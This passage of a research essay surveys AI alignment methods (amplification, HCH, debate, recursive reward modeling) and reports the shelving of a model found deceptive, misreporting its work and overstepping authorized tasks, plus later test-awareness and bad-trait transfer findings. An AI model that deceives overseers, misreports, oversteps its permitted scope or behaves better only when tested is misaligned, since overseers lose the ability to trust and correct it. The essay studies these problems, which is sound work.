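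The argument that alignment is ability therefore refutes the idea that alignment training generally makes assistants worse. For most current uses, the training has made them better, and competition will probably keep pushing developers to remove the misbehavior that users notice. The argument gives much less reason to expect developers to remove misbehavior that users don't notice, the kind that matters most when an assistant plans a whole quarter.

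### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Its reasons closely resemble Cotra's tradeoff. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misstated what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

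Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was better at finishing hard jobs and showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. But it could keep pursuing a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that was unsafe. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles.

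A simple model shows why. When the founder's assistant meets an obstacle, such as a locked supplier database, it must judge whether she would want it to find a way around. Suppose its evidence is a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and with a mean $d$ points higher when she would approve than when she would not. If the number is above a threshold, the assistant works around the obstacle without asking. The table shows how often it does so when she would approve, depending on how often the developer lets it do so when she would not.

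| Quality of judgment | Oversteps in 20% of forbidden cases | Oversteps in 5% | Oversteps in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 1$ | 56% | 26% | 9% |
| $d = 2$ | 88% | 64% | 37% |
| $d = 3$ | 98% | 91% | 75% |

Along each row the tradeoff is strict, so a developer who lowers the threshold to reduce laziness gets more overstepping. Moving down the table reduces both. An assistant with $d = 3$ that oversteps in 1 percent of forbidden cases completes more of the permitted work than one with $d = 1$ that oversteps in 20 percent. So a tradeoff can exist within every model while successive models improve in both respects, as GPT-6 Astra did. Steven Byrnes made the more general claim, in the title of a 2021 post, that dials trading safety against capability are inevitable in advanced AI.

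GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a case of moving along a row, but the reports do not establish this. They give no rates for either laziness or overstepping, and OpenAI said it still had to investigate what caused the regression. Some other change in training could have made the model both more persistent and less honest. Most of the details also come from one interview that Jain gave to the *Wall Street Journal*, so agreement among the news stories does little to confirm them.

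The case is stronger evidence about whether a company will give up capability for alignment. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI cancelled the model on the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI gave up a more persistent agent when one would have been especially valuable, so competition evidently does not always force developers to release whatever works best. But releasing it would also have been unusually risky. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A developer under less scrutiny might have decided differently.

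The case provides no evidence about undiscovered strategies, because the testers understood what GPT-6.1 Astra was doing when it exceeded its authority, and they objected to it. Nobody had to decide whether to trust a good plan that no one could understand.

OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new model as OpenAI's most capable for complex professional work, including building financial models. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The two months are a poor estimate of how long alignment delayed the release, because they include a pause that had its own causes and because OpenAI ended up with a different model.

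It is also unclear how much the delay improved alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Misleading reports were one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so the model it did release had a form of the same fault. The comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether the fault had become less severe since GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 of recognizing when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz suspects that its similar scores hide worse behavior outside the tests.

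## How amplification is meant to escape the tradeoff

With the methods described so far, a developer chooses how far a model may depart from human judgment, and every choice sacrifices some alignment or capability. Amplification keeps this departure small and instead improves the overseer by giving a person AI helpers. The developer trains each new model to copy the decisions that the person makes with their help.

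Amplification accepts Cotra's first three premises, so it doesn't require anyone to write down the true objective, doesn't let a learner search freely for ways to raise a proxy, and still relies mainly on staying close to human judgment for safety. It challenges the fourth premise, that staying close limits what a learner can achieve. A learner that copies one unaided person is limited in this way, but it should be able to achieve more if its overseer can decide as well as a large team.

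### The loop, with the product launch as an example

The full scheme, *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), alternates two procedures. Amplify(H, A) is a human overseer, H, working with many copies of a model A. Distill(X) is a fast model trained by a narrow method, such as imitation, to decide as X would.

```
A[0] = Distill(H)
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    A[t] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t-1]))
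```

Suppose H is an experienced human assistant who has one day to plan the founder's quarter. He picks a date in March, books a hall and writes to the suppliers. A[0] learns to imitate him and would produce much the same plan. (Cotra assumes imitation learning far more powerful than anyone had in 2018, so that A[0] is nearly as good as H.) A[0]'s plans contain no ideas that H lacks, but it works much faster than he does, and many copies can run at once.

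In the first round, H gets ten copies of A[0] and gives each a part of the problem. One goes through two years of orders from the packaging supplier, another works out how long the company can pay its staff if sales start late, and a third lists which of the founder's commitments could be moved. Each copy does roughly what H would do if he had a whole day for that question. H learns that the supplier is late about half the time and that the cash will last until the end of April. He moves the launch back two weeks and orders some of the boxes from a second printer. Working this out alone would have taken him about eleven days. The developer collects many decisions like this and trains A[1] to make them directly.

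In the second round, H works with ten copies of A[1] and can give each a question that would occupy a whole team. One copy plans a launch in May, another plans a launch in a different country, and a third looks for ways the March plan could fail. H now compares complete plans instead of collecting facts for one. The developer trains A[2] to reproduce H's decisions.

With ten helpers per round, the number of people that A[t] stands in for is

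$$N_t = 1 + 10\,N_{t-1}, \qquad N_0 = 1,$$

which gives 11 for A[1], 111 for A[2] and more than a million for A[6]. H never manages more than ten helpers. If each model needs 10,000 worked examples, training A[0], A[1] and A[2] takes 30,000 days of human work. Having teams of 111 people produce the examples for A[2] would take 1.11 million.

These numbers measure only the amount of labor. A team of 111 plans a launch better than one person only if the problem divides into parts that people can work on separately, and if someone can put the answers back together. When that works, the team may produce a plan that no single person would have found, even though no member does anything unusual. Amplification depends on this possibility for its extra ability, and the same possibility made the third premise doubtful for long tasks.

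Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, merge the rounds into one continuous process. The human answers a question by asking the current version of the main model a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, and then writing a final answer. A second model learns to predict which subquestions he asks and how he combines the replies. It then takes his place for most of the training, so he has to demonstrate only how to divide questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than demonstrating whole tasks. At first the main model's replies are random and the human does everything himself. The model learns to give his simplest answers, he uses those to give slightly better ones, and the model learns from these in turn, so the answers it is trained on stay modestly better than its own.

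The main model learns from questions and final answers, without the subquestions in between. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But the finished model may reach its answers by a different method from the one H used. The founder cannot check A[2]'s plan by reading the work of 111 imaginary assistants, because there is no record of that work.

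### The parallel with AlphaGo Zero

The loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, as Christiano explains in his 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The search before each move corresponds to amplification, and training the network to pick the search's moves directly corresponds to distillation. As the network improves, so does the search that uses it. Learning stops at a *fixed point*, where searching no longer changes the network's choices in a way it can learn.

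For a personal assistant, Christiano wants to replace tree search with something closer to thinking for longer, such as breaking a question down and answering the parts separately. Tree search looks for whatever best achieves a stated goal, so running it on a simple goal in the real world would bring back the danger in the second premise. Christiano suggests that if a model already has the goal of being aligned, more time to think may make it both smarter and better aligned.

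The parallel does not extend to how each system's errors are corrected. A game of Go always produces a winner, even if both players choose their moves at random, and AlphaGo Zero's training uses that result to correct the network's estimates. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that a model consulting copies of itself gets no such signal. The reply conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

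Ten copies of A[0] will share any mistaken belief of H's, and the loop has no outside check to expose it. A Go network that overrated an opening would lose games with it, but in amplification, what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H divides questions and combines the replies. This implicit standard also makes the method usable on fuzzy tasks.

### Why each model is supposed to stay aligned

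The safety argument has the form of a proof by induction. A[0] is aligned because it narrowly imitates a well-meaning person. If A[t] is aligned, then so is H working with copies of A[t], and so is A[t+1], which narrowly imitates that team. Every model in the series is then aligned, however capable it is. Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary for this to work, though probably not sufficient.

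1. Distillation preserves alignment. Narrow training produces a faster model that acts as its overseer would, adds no aims of its own, and loses nothing important that the overseer values.
2. Amplification preserves alignment. There is a way to combine many calls to an aligned model that reliably avoids creating a misaligned whole.
3. Some humans can amplify without limit. Given enough time, memory and assistants about as intelligent as themselves, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

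The condition on distillation is stricter than Cotra's third premise, which is only that narrow training reduces the risk. An induction over many rounds needs the risk to stay close to zero in each. Christiano adds that the overseer has to be smart enough relative to the model in training, which amplification is supposed to ensure. Hubinger suggests that the stronger overseer, H and his helpers, also examine the model for signs of deception, either each time its training target changes or continuously, with their verdict as part of the training. Occasional inspections may come too late, since a model that has already become deceptive may hide the signs. Training on the verdict could stop deception from developing, but it could also produce a model that has only learned to pass inspection.

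The hope for amplification is that each copy does what a decent human assistant would do, and that a person directs the work. This makes good results plausible but not guaranteed. In a critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky objects that a system made of aligned agents is not always aligned.

The condition on human ability concerns capability, not safety. The condition is that there is a threshold of general intelligence above which people can make up for any lack of talent with time and delegation, and that some people are above it. If nobody is, successive models eventually stop improving, and the founder might have a safe assistant that is no better than a good human team.

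Leike and colleagues, who make a similar inductive argument for their own scheme, consider it an open question whether mistakes grow from one round to the next. A rough model shows what the answer depends on. Let $e_t$ be the share of A[t]'s answers that are badly wrong, $d$ the share of new errors that each distillation adds, and $m$ the chance that a helper's error gets past H and spoils the joint decision. With ten helpers,

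$$e_{t+1} \approx d + 10\,m\,e_t.$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.1 percent. If H catches 95 percent of his helpers' errors, the error rate levels off at 0.2 percent. If he catches 80 percent, the error rate roughly doubles every round and reaches 6.3 percent by A[5]. It levels off only if he catches more than 90 percent, and with more helpers he would have to catch an even larger share. The errors his helpers learned from him will be the hardest for H to catch, because he is likely to make the same ones while checking. Leike and colleagues suggest training some agents specifically to look for mistakes and counteract them.

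### HCH, the idealized limit

If the loop ran forever and every step worked perfectly, it would approach what Christiano calls *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. He answers easy questions himself and splits hard ones into easier ones, so each line of questions can end.

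Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems. For the founder, HCH would be the advice her best human assistant would give after consulting as many copies of himself as he needed. With HCH, people can ask whether such advice would be good without first settling whether any real training process could produce it. Hubinger notes that a learner would fully match HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training time. Even then, HCH's tree of people might fail at problems that require a flash of insight, if nobody can break the insight into steps.

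Christiano also saw that the tradeoff could return inside HCH. Making Hugh more guarded makes the system more likely to reflect his interests but less capable. When Hugh can't follow a copy's reasons for a recommendation, he can ask other copies to explain and check them, which an unaided founder could not do. If he still doesn't understand, he faces the same choice as the people with the incomprehensible accelerator design. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could be both careful and capable enough.

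A reader of the essay raised a stranger difficulty. Mathematically, HCH is any process $F$ that satisfies

$$F = \text{Amplify}(H, F),$$

and more than one process may do so. Imagine a text so manipulative that anyone who reads it repeats it as his own answer. A machine that gave this text in reply to every question would satisfy the definition, since Hugh would consult it, read the text and repeat it. The loop has some protection because it starts from a person with no machine, so after any number of rounds it has built a finite tree with an unaided human at the end of every branch. That makes it unlikely to begin with such a text, but if one of the copies ever produced one, nothing in the definition would stop it from spreading to everyone who consulted that copy.

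### Distillation by imitation, approval or reward

The inductive argument is strongest when the developer distills by imitation. Other distillation methods can produce more capable models, and Hubinger compares how each affects the argument.

| What the model learns to do | Idealized limit | Gain in ability | Effect on the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer the amplified overseer would give | HCH, a tree made only of people | Speed, and the work of many people at once | Simplest case, since all the planning comes from humans |
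| Give the answer the amplified overseer would approve most | A tree in which people alternate with models that seek their approval | Ideas that no person would have had | Models may learn to win approval for bad answers |
| Earn the most reward over many steps, from a reward model that the amplified overseer trains | A tree in which people alternate with models that maximize a learned reward | New ideas and long-term strategies | Models may also plan ahead to influence the result |

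If A[1] is trained on approval, it might suggest selling the founder's product through hardware shops, which neither H nor any copy of A[0] would have thought of. H and his helpers only have to recognize that the idea is good. But A[1] would also earn approval for a bad idea that sounds good to all eleven of them. To predict what A[2] will do, a developer has to understand both people and several generations of models trained to win their approval. Hubinger mentions a way to recover HCH, in which H scores each answer by how close it is to what he would have said before seeing it. This restores the simpler argument but gives up the ideas that H and his helpers wouldn't have thought of.

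Reinforcement learning on a learned reward goes further, because the model can take an action that gets a low rating now to reach a better result later. The results on overoptimization then apply again, to a reward model that learned from a stronger overseer. Hubinger adds that if each model in the tree optimizes for the final outcome, the models might compete for control of it, which would damage both alignment and capability.

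A reader of Cotra's summary objected to using one name for such different designs. He thought amplification was safe if each model imitated the amplified overseer, because it would then be imitating a large group of humans, but unsafe if each model optimized a reward from that overseer. Christiano, however, has said he prefers distillation that maximizes the overseer's approval, and he and his colleagues suspect that many important applications will need a learned reward. The version with the clearest safety argument may therefore be too weak to compete, and a developer who chooses a stronger one faces the same kind of choice between broad and narrow training that amplification was meant to avoid. The developer may still have better options than without amplification, since H with ten helpers is harder to fool than H alone.

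### Debate and recursive reward modeling

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose strengthening the overseer by having two copies of an AI argue in front of a human judge, with each trained to win. For example, one might tell the founder to launch in March and the other to launch in May. The first argues that the company will run out of cash in April, the second replies that the bank has already extended its credit, and they continue until one has no answer that could change her mind. She hears only one line of argument rather than everything relevant to the date, but each debater has a reason to steer it to the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues prove that, in an idealized debate where both sides play perfectly, a judge who can carry out only quick calculations can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can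 solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. By judging a single AI's answers, she could decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Whether debate works with people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle this for any particular setting. The later *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) analyzes how superintelligent debaters would play.

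Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modeling*, in which the helpers assist the overseer in judging work rather than producing it. The user first trains a simple agent with a reward model learned from her own feedback. That agent then helps her evaluate the work of a more capable agent, which helps her evaluate the next. Their example is an AI that writes a fantasy novel. The user doesn't have time to read every draft, so her helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The founder's helpers could check a launch plan's budget, its delivery dates and its claims about her contracts. The scheme is a form of amplification that distills by reinforcement learning, and it depends on each evaluation task being simpler than the work it evaluates. The user also has to divide the evaluation so that it covers everything she cares about, because training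 can sacrifice an aspect that nobody assesses, just as it can sacrifice an attribute that a proxy omits. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for aspects the proposal omits.

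## Objections to amplification and tests of it

The safety argument for amplification is an induction over training rounds, so it fails if any round goes badly wrong. Critics doubt that errors will stay small, that near-copies of safe people are safe, that people can divide hard problems into parts they can judge, and that imitation is strong enough for distillation.

### Errors that build up

The second round's model, A[2], stands in for 111 people. Suppose its launch plan is sound only if all 111 pieces of work are right, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The plan then has a $0.99^{111}$, or about 33 percent, chance of being sound.

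Real plans tolerate more errors, because many mistakes do little damage and H catches others. Even so, Christiano wrote in 2016 that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach without a good remedy. He proposed *reliability amplification*, in which three copies of a model discuss the same question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then marks the answers it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If copies that are working correctly can always recognize a bad answer, the group fails only when most of the copies fail at the same time.

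| Copies per question | Chance that one answer is wrong | Chance that at least one of 111 answers is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.11% |

These figures assume that the vote itself never goes wrong. Schulman (2003) gives the calculation for an electronic circuit that takes a majority vote of three inputs. If each input is wrong with probability $a$ and the vote malfunctions with probability $\varepsilon$, the output is wrong with probability

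$$(1-\varepsilon)\big(a^3+3a^2(1-a)\big)+\varepsilon\big((1-a)^3+3a(1-a)^2\big).$$

If the inputs are wrong 10 percent of the time and the vote fails 1 percent of the time, the error rate falls to 3.7 percent, but it rises to 22 percent if the vote fails 20 percent of the time. The mathematician John von Neumann noted that this method stops helping once the vote fails one time in six, however good the inputs are.

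Voting works very well on some tasks. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, an online note, describes MAKER, a 2025 system that completed a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples from language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and each step had one right move that a computer could verify. The note argues that weaker checks can also work if they accept right answers more often than wrong ones and don't all make the same mistakes. For example, if 101 independent checkers are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

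Copies of one model are far from independent, and even different models share many mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Voting can even make a common mistake more likely. If each copy gets a question wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time. Christiano intended reliability amplification for rare failures that could occur in any copy on any question, and he treated questions that the model nearly always gets wrong as a separate problem.

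Voting among copies of a model is also harder on fuzzy tasks, which can have many good answers. Three copies that are all working correctly may propose three different plans for a launch. Christiano imagines a model that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree that their answers are good, voting never brings the error rate below 1 percent. Long tasks are harder still, because whoever takes over a half-finished plan has to understand the reasoning behind it.

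The discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the question, so improving reliability reduces ability somewhat. Suppose a round of amplification adds 3 points of ability but makes errors 100 times as common, and a round of voting subtracts 1 point but makes errors a tenth as common. Two rounds of voting cancel the extra errors, and the system still gains 1 point. If each round of voting subtracted 2 points, the system would lose 1 point. Christiano thought a net gain was plausible but far from certain.

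### Copies that are almost exact

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a decent person would be as safe as that person, but he doubts that a nearly exact copy would be, because of what he calls the *X-and-only-X problem*. Anyone can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. Similarly, if people accept A[1] because they can't tell its decisions from H's, they have ruled out only the differences they can detect.

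Yudkowsky also thinks that exact imitation takes more ability than doing the job well. For example, a program needs more skill to fool a scholar with its imitation of a great Go player than to beat that player. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A developer would therefore need a very powerful learner before the first round, and would have to trust it to imitate faithfully. Yudkowsky asks why a developer who already had a learner that powerful and trustworthy would need amplification.

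Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and doesn't rely on it. He wants H and his helpers to examine how a model reaches its decisions, so they can notice a harmful side effect. He also wants ways to find the situations in which a model would behave worst. An imperfect copy could then make many mistakes without pursuing anything harmful. He considers both problems hard and says he would largely lose hope in his approach if either proved impossible.

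Precautions could also make the scheme require too much computation. Yudkowsky recalled a version that trained a million different predictors and compared them to expose the unfaithful ones. Christiano replied that there might be ways to do this with less computation, but he had become pessimistic about the method. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it, because other developers would use something faster.

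A reader of their exchange defended imperfect copies by distinguishing small inaccuracies from deliberate deception. The reader argued that if H would never disguise a harmful plan as a harmless one, a copy that did so would be a very poor copy. This resembles Cohen and Hutter's argument about imitation and has the same weakness, since a large difference in character may show up as a very small difference in recorded behavior.

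A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues supports Yudkowsky's concern about undetectable differences. They gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. When the model writing the lists had learned to behave badly, the copy also picked up some of the bad behavior, even though the lists looked harmless. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model.

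In amplification, H's helpers and the next model would probably share a base model. A trait that nobody can see in the training examples could therefore pass from one round to the next. However, the teacher had the trait before the experiment, so the result does not show that distillation creates new aims.

### Safe helpers in an unsafe team

Yudkowsky's other objection is that the good intentions of a team's members can guide only what each of them understands. He imagines a bureaucracy whose members each work for one day, pass on messages and never see the whole problem. He compares each member to the man in John Searle's thought experiment who follows rules for arranging Chinese characters. The man can take part in a conversation without knowing Chinese, but he can't use the conversation to order the food he likes.

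Suppose the team's members start with only arithmetic and can learn algebra in their one day, and the team has to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Yudkowsky doesn't see how they could do it except by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program. Their decency would then have no influence on the program's purpose.

Christiano answers that misalignment comes from particular processes that optimize for the wrong thing, and that he never argued that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He would start with weak helpers that contain no such process, combine them without adding one, and repeat. He concedes that well-meaning helpers could still create one. For example, if H's team generates thousands of slogans and keeps the one its members like most, it has started a process that selects for slogans that manipulate them.

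Christiano traces much of the disagreement to how far people can divide difficult thinking into simple parts while still understanding what they are doing. He proposed to settle the question with experiments on tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

### Experiments on dividing the work

The research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw a small part of an argument could together judge the whole argument. The arguments were about 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims that had their own quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges rejected any step, the claim counted as false.

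| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Dividing the argument helped, but these figures are optimistic because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Other reasonable rules gave accuracies of 55 to 67 percent for the most detailed arguments, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim. The 2,722 judgments varied widely, even among people judging the same step.

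The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was false. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which seemed like good evidence. The full review made clear that the activists were adults, but the clues were scattered and no short quotation contained them. Another review praised a film through a paragraph of description in which no single sentence said much about the film's quality. The founder may face the same problem if a supplier's emails each sound friendly but together suggest that the supplier is about to drop her.

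In a 2018 experiment by the same organization, programmers each had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming problem before handing the notes and code to someone new. Working alone, one of them would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people because nobody had time to find it.

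The relay experiment did not compare the method rigorously with ordinary work, and players might have improved with practice. Players made the best progress when someone had left a clear next step that made sense without the rest of the problem, such as writing a quick test for prime numbers. H would need to find such steps for every part of a product launch.

Christiano and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the division of work doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10 percent better than one copy, the next model can still learn from the improvement. The copies can work one after another, and H doesn't have to manage competition among them. But small gains are useful only if they continue round after round and distillation loses less than amplification adds.

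### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

People may be unable to find the wrong step in an argument even when they can divide it into steps that they understand. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe how this problem arose in experiments with human debaters and judges. They had already found rules against simpler tricks. For example, questioning a saved copy of a debater from earlier in the debate can reveal that the debater has since shifted the meaning of a statement. They found no such rule against arguments whose errors people can't locate, which they call *obfuscated arguments*.

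In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, two debaters argue about whether a very large number has any prime factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some value $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so one of these statements must be false, but can't tell which without solving a famously hard problem. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake somewhere. A judge would probably see through this case, but Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

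Suppose an assistant supports a May launch with an argument of 1,000 steps that must all be right, and one is wrong. If the founder checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2 percent chance of finding the mistake. For a 95 percent chance, she would have to check 950. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 20 checks have an 88 percent chance of exposing a bad argument. She can therefore trust arguments that are short or whose conclusions hold despite a few mistakes. Barnes and Christiano think that no such argument supports many important decisions.

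The problem also affects amplification, since H relies on step-by-step reasoning to check what his helpers tell him. Someone who has bought packaging for thirty years may have seen similar cases and be rightly confident that a supplier will fail, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a newcomer can verify. A model trained on millions of examples could have many such intuitions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but too long to write out in a form people can judge.

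These difficulties weaken the earlier theorem that a judge with limited time could decide any problem in PSPACE by listening to a debate. The theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters' computing time is also limited, Barnes and Christiano expect that a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, which is roughly the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a fast, randomized check can verify.

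In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a debate between a *prover*, which divides a claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator*, which gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. The estimator can doubt the whole argument without locating the flaw, and the prover gains nothing from a division that neither side can assess. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as the opponent, provided the argument is *stable*, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. The 1,000-step case for May is not stable. The proof therefore supports using this kind of debate for decisions that have stable arguments behind them, but it doesn't show that the founder's decisions do.

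### When reward replaces imitation

If imitation is too weak for distillation, a developer might train the model on the team's approval or a learned reward instead, but the model would then be optimizing a proxy again.

Hubinger thinks that imitating human language could compete with other methods on general decision-making, though not on tasks such as fine motor control. If he is right, an assistant that mostly writes and plans might not need reinforcement learning. Christiano prefers training on approval. He argues that this method limits a model much less when the overseer is a person with a team of AI helpers, because the model can rely on the team's judgment of long-term consequences. He also sees an advantage in reliability. An overseer who malfunctions once in a hundred ratings changes the average reward by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a well-trained model should still avoid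 very bad actions.

However, a better judge allows only somewhat stronger optimization. In the earlier example of a judge who understood the founder's wishes, one reply in a thousand fooled the judge before optimization, and 76 percent did at an optimization strength of $\beta = 40$. Suppose that H's helpers catch so many of these that, before optimization, only one reply in 100,000 still fools him. The share at $\beta = 40$ falls to 3 percent, but it rises to 63 percent at $\beta = 60$ and reaches 76 percent again at about $\beta = 63$. Making the judge a hundred times harder to fool therefore allows only about 58 percent more optimization at the same risk.

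The tradeoff therefore returns in a milder form. A developer can use the stronger overseer to increase capability at the same risk, or to reduce risk at the same capability. The risk stays low over many rounds only if the overseer improves at least as fast as the models learn to exploit the remaining mistakes.

### Early tests of the loop

The first experiments with the full loop used puzzles instead of human questions. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. In another, a rule $\sigma$ moves each of 64 objects to a new position, and the model has to say where an object ends up after $k$ moves. The overseer was a short computer program that divided questions into easier ones. To find the result of 20 moves, it asked for the result of 10 moves and then for the result of 10 more, using

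$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big).$$

The model eventually did about as well as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. It also needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

This shows that the loop can stay stable without an outside signal of success, at least when the method of dividing tasks is correct. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this result provides no evidence about whether people can divide real tasks. H may divide up a launch wrongly, and no amount of training on his decisions would correct the mistake.

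In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a much fuzzier task, summarizing whole books. A version of GPT-3 summarized short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People wrote and compared summaries of individual pieces, so they could train the model without reading the book. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the summaries people wrote, then used reinforcement learning on a reward model that predicted people's preferences.

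People who had read the books rated the final summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. About 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, similar to the average human summary, and about 15 percent scored 5. Many of the model's summaries read more like a list of events than an account of the story. A model that summarizes a section without knowing the ending may leave out a detail that seems unimportant but turns out to be crucial. Later models can read a whole book at once, so the low scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But the loss of context is still a problem for any task too large for the overseer to take in.

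### Debate and critique with language models

More recently, researchers have mostly studied debate and criticism, which are easier to test than the full loop. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* explains the hope behind having AI systems debate in front of a human. People would rely on an answer only after the debate had led them to understand why it was correct, instead of deferring to the model.

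Some results fit this hope. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing one adviser who might be lying. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive helped the judges. This is a good sign because a debater trained to win will become more persuasive.

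In these tests, the debaters could quote a text that the judge had not seen. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared this setting with others, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to defend a right or a wrong answer. When the debaters had extra text, judges also did better with debate than alone. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics and logic, the comparison with an unaided judge was mixed. A founder might therefore benefit more from a debate about what her contracts say than from one about whether her market is ready.

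In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a subject about which people have strong opinions. They asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. People were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser. The gain was about 15 points for those who began with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for skeptics. The test shows that debate can help people overcome some of their own biases. It doesn't show that debate can resolve questions on which experts disagree, because the claims had accepted answers.

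Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in strength between overseer and model grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat the other, then estimated how well oversight would work if each trusted model helped to supervise a slightly stronger one, as in amplification. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 10 points in 11 games.

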